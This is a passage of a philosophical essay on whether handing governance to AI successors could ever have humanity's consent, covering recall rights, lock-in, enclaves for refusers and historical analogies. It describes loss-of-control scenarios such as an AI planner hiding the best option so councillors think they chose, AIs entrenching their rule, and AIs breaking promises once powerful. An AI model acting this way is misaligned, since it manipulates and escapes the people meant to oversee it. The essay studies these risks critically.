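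Bentham's Bulldog also answers the worry about irreversibility by saying that keeping power in human hands could be irreversible too, and that humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He doesn't find it obvious that leaving power with humans, who might later pass it to AIs, is safer than giving it to AIs, who might later pass it to humans. He would be right if the two transfers were equally easy, but people can give up power in any later year, and after that they must rely on the AIs to return it. He does recommend a legal way to reverse a handover that happens early, when people know least about the AIs.

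### Noticing, deciding and enforcing

A right of recall is useful only while people can notice that something is wrong, decide together to take power back, and enforce that decision. Each of these abilities can fade even if the right stays in the constitution.

People will find it hard to notice that they are losing control if AIs supply their information. The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled how humans lose control of groups that include AIs, as Boudreaux describes in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). An organisation can automate people out of a decision or let AIs join the group that decides. In the case Boudreaux considers subtlest, the AI casts no vote but chooses which options people see. If a city's AI planner lists four sites for a hospital and leaves out the best one, the councillors who vote on the list will think they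 made the choice. A reader of Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* had a similar worry about a president who makes every decision himself but relies on an AI's briefings, and called this "epistemic handoff".

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to measure such things when a new model appears. The override rate is ambiguous by itself because it also falls when the AI improves. A fall in the time people spend on each decision would be harder to explain that way.

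People also trust machines more than they should. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of drivers let a partly self-driving car hit an object on the road.

To decide on a recall, people must believe they could govern without the AIs, and fairly soon that belief could be false. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems wears away the skills that overseers need. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues offers some direct evidence from medicine. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they started using it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

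A reader who responded to *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* thought that keeping human institutions would not be enough. The post expects people to spend the handover advising the AIs and reviewing their proposals. The reader pointed out that reviewing someone else's plan doesn't exercise the ability to make one, and that people can judge difficult work only because they have done similar work themselves. Their reviews may still sound competent long after they have lost the ability. This problem grows as the AIs perform better, because a trained human reserve then looks more like a waste of money.

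The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, because satellite signals can fail. A society that wanted to be able to take back control from AI might likewise maintain its human officials' skills by having them run one ministry without AI for a month each year. They would probably do the work worse, and some people would suffer as a result, so voters would be under constant pressure to drop the practice.

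If a handover needed almost everyone's approval to begin, a recall vote shouldn't need a large majority to end it, especially when most of the voters were never asked about the handover. A simple majority seems the most that anyone could reasonably require.

Enforcement is the last ability and the hardest to keep. Boudreaux notes that once AIs are in control, they would have to decide to give power back, and that removing them from every institution would be slow and expensive. Competition would make this harder. The talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* predicts that companies run by AI would be much faster than companies run by people, even if the AIs did what their makers intended. A country that recalled its AIs while its rivals kept theirs would be at a lasting disadvantage.

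If a right of recall has a 95% chance of surviving each decade in working order, its chance of still working falls to one half after about 135 years and to about 36% (0.95^20) after 200 years.

| Chance of surviving each decade | After 50 years | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

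The 95% is only an illustration, but it isn't pessimistic. If the three abilities fail independently, each needs about a 98.3% chance of surviving a decade for all three to have a 95% chance. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that half of all national constitutions last no longer than about 19 years, which is also Jefferson's figure. That corresponds to a 69% chance of surviving each decade. But many new constitutions keep their predecessors' elections, so a right of recall might outlive the document that created it.

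The calculation also assumes that a lost right never comes back and that the risk stays constant. People can relearn skills and rebuild institutions. Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, for example, and Spaniards approved a democratic constitution three years after he died in 1975. Under AI rule, though, there might never be an event like Franco's death that gives people the chance to rebuild.

### Why AI rule could be unusually stable

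Human regimes end for reasons that might not apply to AIs. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists four: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. A world government would have no foreign rivals. AI systems don't age, and with copies in many places they could survive accidents and assassination. Loyal AIs could also outnumber potential rebels and monitor them easily. Ageing may matter less than expected, since the paper cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if people did not age.

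Finnveden and colleagues also describe how an institution made of AIs could stop its goals from drifting. It could store the original goals digitally and use error correction, which repairs damaged data, to keep them exact for millions of years. If a new problem came up, it could start a fresh copy of an AI with the original values, explain the situation and ask for a decision. Several copies could learn the facts in different ways and then vote. If each of nine copies has an independent 5% chance of judging wrongly, a majority will be wrong about once in 30,000 votes. But voting doesn't help against a mistake that all nine share, so this method would also preserve any error in the original goals.

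They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They claim this will be feasible once AI can do everything people can, but they don't predict that anybody will do it. They are less sure that developers can give AIs the intended goals, and they warn that if developers fail but keep building, misaligned AIs may end up in charge.

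People could give up control for good without deciding to all at once. An institution might first invest in lasting a few decades, then a few centuries, and there might be no particular moment at which its values became fixed. Finnveden and colleagues expect people to want some stability just to stay safe during their own lifetimes, because AI could speed up wars and changes of power. This is a reason for caution about trial periods, since voters could approve twenty years of AI rule to get through an emergency, and the measures that kept those years calm could make the rule hard to end.

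Their definition of lock-in doesn't fit questions of consent very well. They say that a feature of the future is locked in once an informed observer could predict that it will last. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), asks whether anyone can still change it. Suppose that people under AI rule could dismiss the AIs at any election but were so content that they never would. AI rule would be locked in under the first definition but not under the second. The second matters more for consent, because people who could end AI rule and choose not to are still agreeing to it, while people who want to end it and can't no longer are.

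The same methods could protect a right of recall. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution might be stable against everything except change by routes that people endorse, such as voting. AIs that would faithfully step down after a vote, and that checked one another for reluctance, could make enforcement far more reliable than 95% a decade. It would be harder for them to preserve people's ability to notice a problem and decide what to do about it. If AIs also ran the schools, the news and the yearly month without AI, they would shape the judgement meant to check them. The voting rule in the recall clause would last as well, so if the founders had required a 99% vote, people might be unable to dismiss the AIs a million years later.

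## Opt-outs and protected territories for those who refuse

People who could stay outside a handover would have much less need of a way to reverse it. Suppose the town has to drink a drug to cure Anna Mohr's ear, but the man next door has his own well without the drug in it. The others can go ahead without his agreement, because he keeps everything he was entitled to refuse to give up and each of them waives only her own claims. Likewise, a handover that people could stay outside would not need unanimous consent, which nobody could obtain from 8.3 billion people.

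Even an imperfect opt-out lowers the share of people who must approve the handover, though only slightly if its guarantee is weak. Under the formula used earlier, if being overruled harms a refuser 99 times as much as being blocked harms a supporter, 99% must approve. Suppose refusers could move to an enclave, a territory where the successors do not rule, and this prevented nine-tenths of that harm. The ratio would fall to 9.9 and the threshold to about 91%. But if the enclave helps only while its guarantee holds, and the guarantee has an even chance of failing, the ratio falls only to about 54 and the threshold to about 98%.

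### The right to leave

Robert Nozick works out the theory in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks the reader to imagine a world containing anyone she likes, and then to go and live there. The people she imagines can also imagine worlds and move to them, so if she invents a world where everyone serves her, her servants will leave for one without her. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine a better one whose other inhabitants would also choose to stay. Nozick calls worlds that forbid people to leave "east-berlins".

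Real people can't create worlds, so he proposes the nearest thing, a framework in which they may found and join communities with almost any rules, as long as nobody is forced to belong. A monastery, a commune and a town run by AI could all exist within it.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas bases a similar picture on freedom of association. He describes a society as an archipelago of groups, many of them illiberal. He argues that the state should not make these groups liberal, but must protect each member's freedom to leave. Scott Alexander designed a world on these lines in an essay condensed in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Small nations try out different ways of life, and a world government called UniGov can override them. According to Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*,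 UniGov's main task is to ensure that every nation lets people leave, since without that right some nations would become prisons or practise slavery.

Children are a difficulty for all three writers. A girl born in a community never chose it, and she may grow up knowing nothing else. Nozick admitted this and wanted some way to ensure that children learn what other communities exist. Kukathas thinks a person can be free to leave even if she would lose a great deal by leaving, and he doesn't require communities to prepare their children for it. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected in 2002 that girls in strict communities often have the least schooling and marry youngest, so those with the most reason to leave are the least able to.

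Poverty can trap adults too. In the 1960s a Hutterite farming colony in Manitoba, whose members own everything in common, expelled several men who had joined another church. The men asked for a share of the colony's property, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused because they had agreed when they joined that they would have no claim to it. They could leave, but with almost nothing after a lifetime's work. Hume similarly objected that a poor peasant has no real choice to emigrate.

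Kukathas thought that the freedom to leave a group depends on a wider society that is open to people who leave. If a worldwide handover left AIs governing everywhere except the enclave, people who wanted to leave either one could only move to the other, which is very far from Nozick's framework.

The people who want AI rule could move instead of those who refuse it. They might found a city or small state under AI government while everyone else stayed where they were. Each resident would then have agreed individually, without a worldwide vote, and only those who wanted the change would have to leave home. This seems the better default for a first experiment. But such a city would soon need the same limits as an enclave, to protect its neighbours.

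### What an enclave would need

| Need | What it has to cover | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Homes, farms and room for later arrivals | Refusers must abandon their homes to reach it |
| Resources | Water, energy, minerals and medicines | Residents depend on goods that only AIs supply |
| Defence | Keeping out armies, settlers and criminals | The outside economy becomes far stronger |
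| Protection from outside effects | Climate, air, oceans and diseases | Harm arrives although nobody crosses the border |
| A way in and out | Grown children, late refusers, people who change their minds | The enclave fills up, or one side closes the border |
| An enforcer | Stopping the stronger side from breaking its promise | The stronger side judges its own conduct |

If 1% of humanity refused and received 1% of the world's land, 83 million people would share about 1.5 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Mongolia. But refusers would come from everywhere, and most good land is already inhabited. A nurse who had to leave Lagos to keep her self-government would still lose her home. Several smaller enclaves in places where many people refused would be kinder, though harder to defend.

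The enclave would become harder to defend every year. If it and the AI-run world began with economies of equal size, and the enclave grew by 3% a year while the other grew by 30%, the AI-run economy would be more than 100,000 times as large after 50 years. By then, no army the enclave could raise would protect it, and its safety would depend on the AIs' goodwill or on other AIs.

Changes to the climate could ruin an enclave even if nobody attacked it. If fusion reactors outside it released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the planet would eventually warm by about 2°C, by the usual estimates of how the climate responds. That much heat is roughly 60 times the energy people use now, and an economy whose energy use grew by 30% a year would reach it in about 16 years. The AIs could avoid this by putting heavy industry in space, but the enclave would need their agreement, since it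 couldn't stop them.

### The Amish exemption

The Amish have obtained a kind of opt-out without a territory. They are a Christian group who farm, avoid most modern technology and try to live apart from the world. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder and two other fathers kept theirs at home after the eighth grade, at 14 and 15, because they thought high school would endanger the children's salvation. A court fined them five dollars each.

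According to Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the US Supreme Court decided for the fathers in 1972 by six votes to one. It held that the law would force the Amish to "abandon belief and be assimilated into society at large" or move somewhere more tolerant. Wisconsin had a strong interest in education, but the judges thought a year or two of high school would add little to the practical training that Amish teenagers already got. They also cited an exemption from Social Security taxes that Congress had allowed. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, exempt members give up the benefits, and their sect must have existed since 1950 and must look after its own dependants.

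The arrangement has worked well for the Amish, with little noticeable burden on their neighbours. About 400,000 Amish now live in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years, mostly because they have large families and most of their children join the church as adults.

Wisconsin v. Yoder, which exempted the Amish from compulsory schooling after eighth grade, has one serious limit as a model for refusing a handover: who qualifies. The judges said that a way of life, "however virtuous and admirable", earns no such exemption if it rests on purely secular reasons. They gave the example of Henry David Thoreau, whose choice to withdraw to a cabin at Walden Pond would not count because he made it in rejection of the values of his time. The Amish could also point to almost three centuries of practice. A person who refused AI rule because she believed in democracy would not qualify,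 and neither would most people who gave a political reason. An opt-out that respected consent would have to accept refusals that aren't religious.

The other limit concerns the children. Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in part, wanted the court to ask them what they wanted. Only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own views, and she agreed with her parents. The majority replied that Wisconsin had never argued that parents were keeping any child from school against the child's will, and left the question open. It also saw no evidence that people who left the Amish would be unable to support themselves. Justice Byron White pointed out that many Amish children do leave when they grow up (Morgan 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*).

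An Amish teenager who leaves with an eighth-grade education has to catch up on a few years of school. A child leaving an enclave that rejected AI could have far more to catch up on, especially if people outside had changed their bodies or minds. Parents who refused would then decide a great deal for their children. So would parents who accepted, and their children might find it even harder to adapt to an enclave without AI.

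### Peoples whom nobody may ask

The uncontacted peoples of the Amazon refuse outside society more completely than the Amish do. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, counts at least 196 such peoples or groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil (*Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples*, 2025). The Brazilian government's latest figure is more cautious, at 115 records of isolated groups, of which officials have confirmed 29 and are still studying 86 (Oliveira, *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados*, 2026).

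Since the 1980s Brazil's policy has been to make no contact with uncontacted Indigenous groups unless they seek it. Officials of Funai, the agency for Indigenous affairs, watch from a distance, restrict access to the land and try to keep intruders out. Even friendly contact can be lethal, because these groups have no immunity to common diseases. Survival International says more than 80% of newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon typically die of disease.

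Even asking uncontacted peoples for their consent is dangerous. Survival International concludes that "no contact means no consent, and no consent means no contact", so outsiders may not mine, log or build on their land. Locke took living quietly under a government as consent to it, but here silence counts as refusal, and the people who want a change have to stay away. Any worldwide vote on a handover would have to treat these groups the same way, since nobody could explain the question to them.

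The policy is a good one, but Brazil enforces it badly. Loggers, miners, ranchers and drug traffickers enter the forest illegally. According to Survival International, logging threatens nearly 65% of the world's uncontacted groups and mining more than 40%, and almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years. In Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), Daniel Aristizabal, who leads an international working group on isolated peoples, said he didn't have enough information to endorse that forecast but agreed that the danger had reached a tipping point.

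In November 2026 a group of isolated Awá came out of the forest in Maranhão and asked for food. Brazil's minister for Indigenous peoples, Eloy Terena, said that this "may be a cry for help" because intruders were closing in, according to dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026). They took food from their Guajajara neighbours, with whom they barely shared a language, and went back into the forest. Survival International put their number at about 20, according to *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026). Funai said it was not seeking contact and that a brief approach doesn't mean a group has given up its isolation. An enclave for people who refuse AI rule should adopt the same principle, so that a refuser who comes out for medicine is not treated as having accepted AI rule.

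Legal protection also comes slowly. Levi (2026), in *Vitória*, reports that workers finished marking the boundary of the Kawahiva people's land in August 2026, more than 27 years after officials confirmed that the Kawahiva existed, and the president still had to sign. Invaders often return to lands that have been marked. Agência Brasil's *Relatório aponta 258 indígenas assassinados e mais violência em 2025* (2026) cites a church-linked group's finding that invasions of marked lands continued in 2025 despite government removal operations, many of them ordered by Brazil's Supreme Court. Funai planned 135 enforcement operations on Indigenous lands for 2026 and 180 for 2027, according to ContilNet Notícias' *Funai prevê ampliar demarcações e proteção até 2027* (2026).

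Outsiders can do great harm without meaning to. Latin America Bureau's *Profit seeking threatens to wipe out the world's last uncontacted tribes* describes how a highway through the land of the Nambikwara brought diseases that killed almost all of them, which the road's planners presumably did not intend.

AI successors might protect such places much better than Brazil does. They could watch every kilometre of a boundary, trace illegal gold and vaccinate outsiders living nearby. Brazil fails largely because it lacks money, reach and political will. Capable successors could make up for the first two, but they would also need the will to protect these places.

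### The Black Hills

The United States lacked the will to keep its promise to the Sioux, a group of peoples that includes the Lakota. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie it set aside what is now western South Dakota for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" and agreed to keep outsiders off. The land included the Black Hills, which are sacred to the Lakota.

In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer found gold in the Black Hills. Miners rushed in, and for a while soldiers removed some of them. The government offered to buy the hills, but the Sioux refused. In November 1875 President Ulysses Grant privately decided that the army would stop keeping miners out. War followed, and the Sioux and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in June 1876. Congress then cut off the food rations many Sioux depended on and refused to restore them until the Sioux gave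 up the hills. Its commissioners got signatures from only about a tenth of the adult men, not the required three-quarters, but Congress took the land by statute in February 1877.

In 1868 the promise was easy for the United States to keep, because hardly any settlers wanted the hills. Once the gold made the hills valuable, the United States stood to gain by breaking the promise, and no other power could enforce it. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about other tribes, that Congress could break treaties with Indian nations without their agreement. The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a law in 1920 that let them.

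In 1980 the Supreme Court finally ruled, by eight votes to one, that the government owed the Sioux compensation. It approved the 1877 value of the land, 17.1 million dollars, plus simple interest at 5% a year, which brought the total to about 105 million after 103 years. Compound interest at the same rate would have made it 2.6 billion. The Sioux tribes have refused the money because they want the land and say they never sold it. The money has stayed in a government account and grown to well over a billion dollars, while some of their reservations are among the poorest places in the country.

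Some Sioux have argued for taking the money, but the tribes have refused it because acceptance would turn a broken promise into a completed sale, at a price set by the buyer's own courts. Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule gives an owner no more protection than this, since it lets others take the property if they pay a price that a court sets. Someone who keeps an enclave only until the successors decide to buy it has the same protection, however generous the payment. In 1985 Senator Bill Bradley proposed returning about 1.3 million acres of federal land in the Black Hills, which would have come much closer to what the Sioux were asking for, but Congress did not pass his bill.

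### Leaving the solar system to people

The largest enclave anyone has proposed is the solar system. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which humans get "unfettered control" of it and a big slice of other resources, while AIs direct the rest of the cosmos. He thinks the two sides want different things, since ordinary morality is mostly about Earth and its surroundings, and nearly all the matter that could support happy lives is much further away. Distant stars would also take so long to reach that people who care little about the far future would give up little by leaving them to AIs. He admits that people would object to ghastly uses of space, such as giant torture chambers. They might also be horrified if the best use turned out to be an enormous population of beings whose lives were barely worth living.

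If people kept the Sun, the AIs would give up only one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, but almost everything within reach in the first decades after a handover. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and the next star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light years away. A spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need more than 42 years to get there.

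The successors could make a much smaller promise and spare only Earth and the sunlight that falls on it. Earth has a radius r of 6,371 kilometres and orbits at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres, so it catches πr² ÷ 4πd² of the Sun's light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its output by leaving a gap for Earth. Many optimists conclude that superintelligent AIs would hardly bother to take Earth's share.

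Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues against that conclusion in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He compares it to expecting $77 from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, because Arnault has $170 billion. The proportion is the same, and Arnault will not send the money, because being able to afford it gives him no reason to. A superintelligence that cared nothing for people would get slightly more of whatever it did want by closing the gap.

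Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could trade their work for the sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But the proof assumes that both countries go on existing, and it doesn't show that a trading partner's work is worth more than the land and energy that partner uses. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, yet people sent many of them to slaughter because their work was worth less than their hay.

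His argument assumes that the AIs would want that much energy. He reasons that companies train AI systems to solve harder and harder problems, which tends to produce systems that use every means available, and that a company with an easygoing AI would build a more ambitious one next. This account of the incentives is plausible but less certain than the arithmetic, because some of the systems could still have goals that a modest amount of energy would satisfy.

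His argument is narrower than its title. He says he is refuting the claim that the solar system's size would protect people from AIs that don't care about them. If the AIs did care, he says, its size would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He seems right about AIs that care nothing for people and about AIs that care a great deal, but size matters if they care only a little. A successor willing to give up one billionth of its income for people's sake would leave Earth its sunlight but keep the rest of the Sun's output.

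Yudkowsky's objection shows that the deal offers no protection if people have misjudged the AIs, but it doesn't defeat the deal, because Bentham's Bulldog would hand over only to AIs that cared a lot. Even if people judged the AIs correctly, though, the AIs might later change their minds. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the deal lets people go on making serious moral errors near home, and thinks this is worth accepting to get better values everywhere else. Successors that went on revising their own values, as he wants them to, might come to disagree. They could decide that the Sun would support vastly more happy minds than people ever will, or that the suffering of wild animals on Earth outweighed an old promise. They might then break the deal, as Congress broke its promise after gold was discovered.

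On the other hand, beings that took morality seriously would probably take promises seriously too, whereas nineteenth-century senators often did not. People could also ask for more than one guarantor. To prevent any company from seizing power through its AI, Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring the leading AIs of several companies to agree on a plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion. The same AIs could watch one another for breaches of the deal. This would protect people if one successor went wrong, but not if all of them came to want the Sun.

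The deal is also between humanity and AIs, so it doesn't determine who governs among humans. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* expects that under any roughly democratic system, most people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies and would never agree to dismantle the Sun. That is probably true, but a minority who wanted to use the solar system differently would then be dissenters inside the enclave and need their own opt-out.

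### What refusers would still lose

A guarantee that held would remove most of what a refuser objects to at the third rung of the ladder. No AI would make her laws, tax her or judge her, and she could keep arguing with her neighbours about how to run things. The guarantee would do more at the fourth rung. Even if everyone outside chose to have no children and left the future to machines, people in the enclave could still have families, so humankind would not end.

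An enclave could not offer a similar opt-out at the second rung. AIs with the power to overrun the whole world could overrun the enclave too, so its residents would depend on their restraint as much as the people who had voted for the AIs. So an enclave could let people refuse an AI government, but it would be useless to anyone who objected to AIs having overwhelming power.

Refusers would also lose their say over what they share with everyone else. Today a farmer in Kenya has some say, through her vote and her government, in international decisions about the climate, the oceans and weapons in orbit. If AIs made those decisions, and also decided which new minds to create and what to do with other stars, she would be safe at home but have no say in any of it. Losing even her small influence would wrong her, just as a government would wrong a woman by taking away her vote even if that vote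 had never decided an election.

Bentham's Bulldog could fairly reply that few people worry about distant galaxies. But many people care about things they will never see, such as whales or prisoners in other countries. Someone who thought it wrong to create trillions of digital minds would not be satisfied if the AIs left her farm alone. The successors could let the enclave veto the worst uses of space, and his own exception for torture chambers supports this, but each veto would give refusers some power over the people and AIs outside.

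Voters might therefore face two separate questions. Each person could decide for herself whether to live under AI government, as long as there was somewhere else to live. But everyone, including the people who chose to stay out, would still need a say in whether AIs may acquire the power to overrun that place or decide the future of everything beyond it.

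## Whether consent is needed, and whether it would be enough

If everyone must have a say in the future beyond their own territory, people who refuse a handover could hold up something that might be very good for enormous numbers of beings. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a handover would take most high-stakes decisions away from people, but he thinks this loss is small compared with the gains. If he is right, it can't matter very much whether people agreed to the handover.

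### The argument from numbers

He argues that humans who stayed in charge might ignore the interests of digital minds, as they now mostly ignore the suffering of wild animals, and that a being whose interests count for nothing loses far more than a person who merely stops being one of the main decision-makers. He also thinks that people would be worst at making the corrections that matter most, because they have already made the moral changes they found easy and the remaining errors are probably ones they are reluctant to give up. On this view, a vote on the handover would leave the final decision to people with these biases.

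This argument has some force. The British Parliament did not need slave owners' consent to abolish slavery in most of the Empire in 1833, because nobody is entitled to veto the end of a wrong he is committing. Likewise, people who tortured digital minds could not complain if someone stopped them without asking. But Parliament abolished slavery without taking away the owners' votes. Stopping the mistreatment of digital minds might take strict laws, and perhaps AI inspectors with the power to enforce them, which is much less than letting AIs make nearly every important decision.

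Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that democracy may be valuable only for its results, noting that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must vote before scientists develop a treatment for it. They don't need to vote, because developing a treatment takes nothing away from them. But a handover is more like giving the treatment, and a doctor must ask each patient before doing that, however little the patient knows about cancer.

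He adds that AIs with better moral judgement than ours would notice if taking power from people was a serious wrong, and could then leave people to run their own affairs. They might, but they would work this out after they had the power, just as Anna Mohr's surgeon could have decided after the operation that he should have asked her.

His claim that a handover could help billions of beings for every person who lost influence is based on Bostrom's estimate that there could one day be a quadrillion (10¹⁵) digital minds for every human, a number he says not to take too literally. He says taking away one person's vote would be worth it if doing so prevented a war that would wipe out a continent.

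Many people doubt that a computer program can be helped or harmed. Let *p* be the chance that digital minds can be helped or harmed, and let *q* be how much more likely they are to be treated well under AI rule than under human rule. The expected number of beings helped for each person disenfranchised is 10¹⁵ × *p* × *q*. The table assumes a small advantage for AI rule, with *q* set at one percentage point.

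| Chance that digital minds can be helped or harmed | Expected number helped per person disenfranchised |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 trillion |
| 1% | 100 billion |
| One in a million | 10 million |
| One in a billion | 10,000 |
| One in a trillion | 10 |

His figure of "billions" is therefore cautious by the standards of his own argument. On that argument, even someone almost certain that machines can't feel anything would have to favour a handover.

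One reason to distrust the calculation is that it would justify killing people as easily as denying them a vote, with billions of beings helped for each person killed. Bentham's Bulldog is a utilitarian and might accept that in principle, but most people think a person still has a claim not to be killed, however many others would benefit.

The calculation also depends heavily on whether *q* is positive. If the AIs that took over were one point *less* likely than humans to treat digital minds well, every figure in the table would be a number of beings harmed. This could happen even with sincere and clever AIs. On the total view in population ethics, the best world is the one with the most total happiness, so an enormous population of lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. On critical-level views, an extra life makes the world better only if its quality is above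 some threshold. Bentham's Bulldog points out that the total view's ideal world might be actively bad by critical-level standards. If AIs chose the wrong theory, they would repeat the mistake a quadrillion times. His six conditions for a handover are meant to prevent this, but the most important one, an aptitude for philosophy, would be the hardest for people to check.

Finally, people could still choose to create very few digital minds. The two theories disagree about whether it would be bad not to create more, and so do most philosophers.

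### Descendants whom nobody approved

Robin Hanson thinks that people who want control over AI values are asking for something no generation has ever had. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He argues that for at least ten thousand years people have passed on their behavior mainly through culture, not DNA, and that developers are now giving AIs human culture, including friendship, music, law and a taste for liberty. He expects AIs to pass these on when they help build better AIs. In his view, fighting them because they seem strange would be like forbidding anyone to leave Earth for fear that people in space would one day outnumber those who stayed.

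Hanson applies the same reasoning to ordinary human descendants in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*. He says cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects that rate to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants would then soon have very different values even without AI, and they might be more powerful than older people still alive. He thinks most people in the past would probably have voted against most of the coming changes if they had really understood them. His example is nuclear energy, which the public saw unusually clearly fifty years ago and, in effect, rejected. He thinks progress has depended partly on widespread ignorance.

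Hanson's argument challenges informed consent, because it implies that well-informed voters would refuse changes that later turned out to be good. He had already been suspicious of attempts to control the future's values. In a piece reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he compared "value totalitarians", who would hold back progress until they were sure what their descendants would value, to governments that give up economic growth to keep political control. The person who reposted the piece replied that we could also call a computer virus our child, but that wouldn't tell us how to treat it. So Hanson needs to show that AIs will resemble descendants in the ways that matter.

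Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, answered Hanson in January 2024. Hanson's argument relies on our being glad that the ancient Greeks didn't manage to make us more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad that the process that produced her didn't produce someone with different values. Future beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks a better test is whether the *Greeks* would be glad if they understood what happened. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps someone could have explained to him why it was wrong. If so, stopping later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

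Hanson can't easily use that defence, because he thinks that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by the modern world even after careful thought. Telling people to be as relaxed about their descendants as the Greeks were would then mean asking them to accept a future that they themselves would find horrifying after careful thought. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates the Greeks' horror, and he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about trying to control what later people value.

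Carlsmith's test also weakens the claim about past voters. People today think those voters would have been wrong to refuse modern life, but people today got their values from modern life. And even if no generation approved its descendants' values, its members could keep voting for as long as they lived, which a handover would not allow.

### What people would say if they knew more

Someone who accepts that consent matters might still doubt that anybody has to ask for it. If an unconscious woman arrives at a hospital bleeding heavily, doctors may give her blood without asking, because she can't answer, waiting could kill her, and nearly everybody in her position would want to live. But doctors may not presume consent when they have evidence that the particular patient would refuse. In 1979 a doctor in Ontario gave blood to Georgette Malette, an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card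 refusing transfusions. He may well have saved her life, but the courts ordered him to pay her 20,000 dollars for battery. The judges in Mohr's case accepted a similar exception for emergencies, but held that the condition of her left ear was not an emergency.

Almost everyone a handover would affect can be asked for consent, unlike an unconscious patient, whose consent doctors presume in an emergency. Presumed consent might be the only kind available for babies and uncontacted peoples, and it might cover an emergency too sudden for a vote, such as a hostile AI that people had to stop within hours. Even then it would justify only what couldn't wait, just as doctors who stop a patient's bleeding while she is unconscious ask her about any other treatment when she wakes up.

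A more ambitious proposal replaces people's actual answers with better-informed ones. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what everyone wants in this sense and act where their wishes agreed. He thought it should be easier for these wishes to stop the AI than to make it act, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%.

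Doing what people would agree to could be a good instruction to give to a successor, but it couldn't replace their consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained why in 1973, when discussing John Rawls, who had based principles of justice on what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for 100 dollars on Monday, when he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he finds out that it is worth far more. A court shouldn't make him sell it for 100 dollars on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

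In Dworkin's example the owner would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas Yudkowsky's people would know more than they do now. But suppose the painting is a worthless forgery, and its owner would gladly take 100 dollars for it if he knew. A buyer still can't leave the money and take the painting. He can tell the owner it is a forgery and make an offer. Dworkin allowed that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to good reasons for an arrangement. Those reasons then have to persuade people, as the surgeon's reasons had to persuade Mohr.

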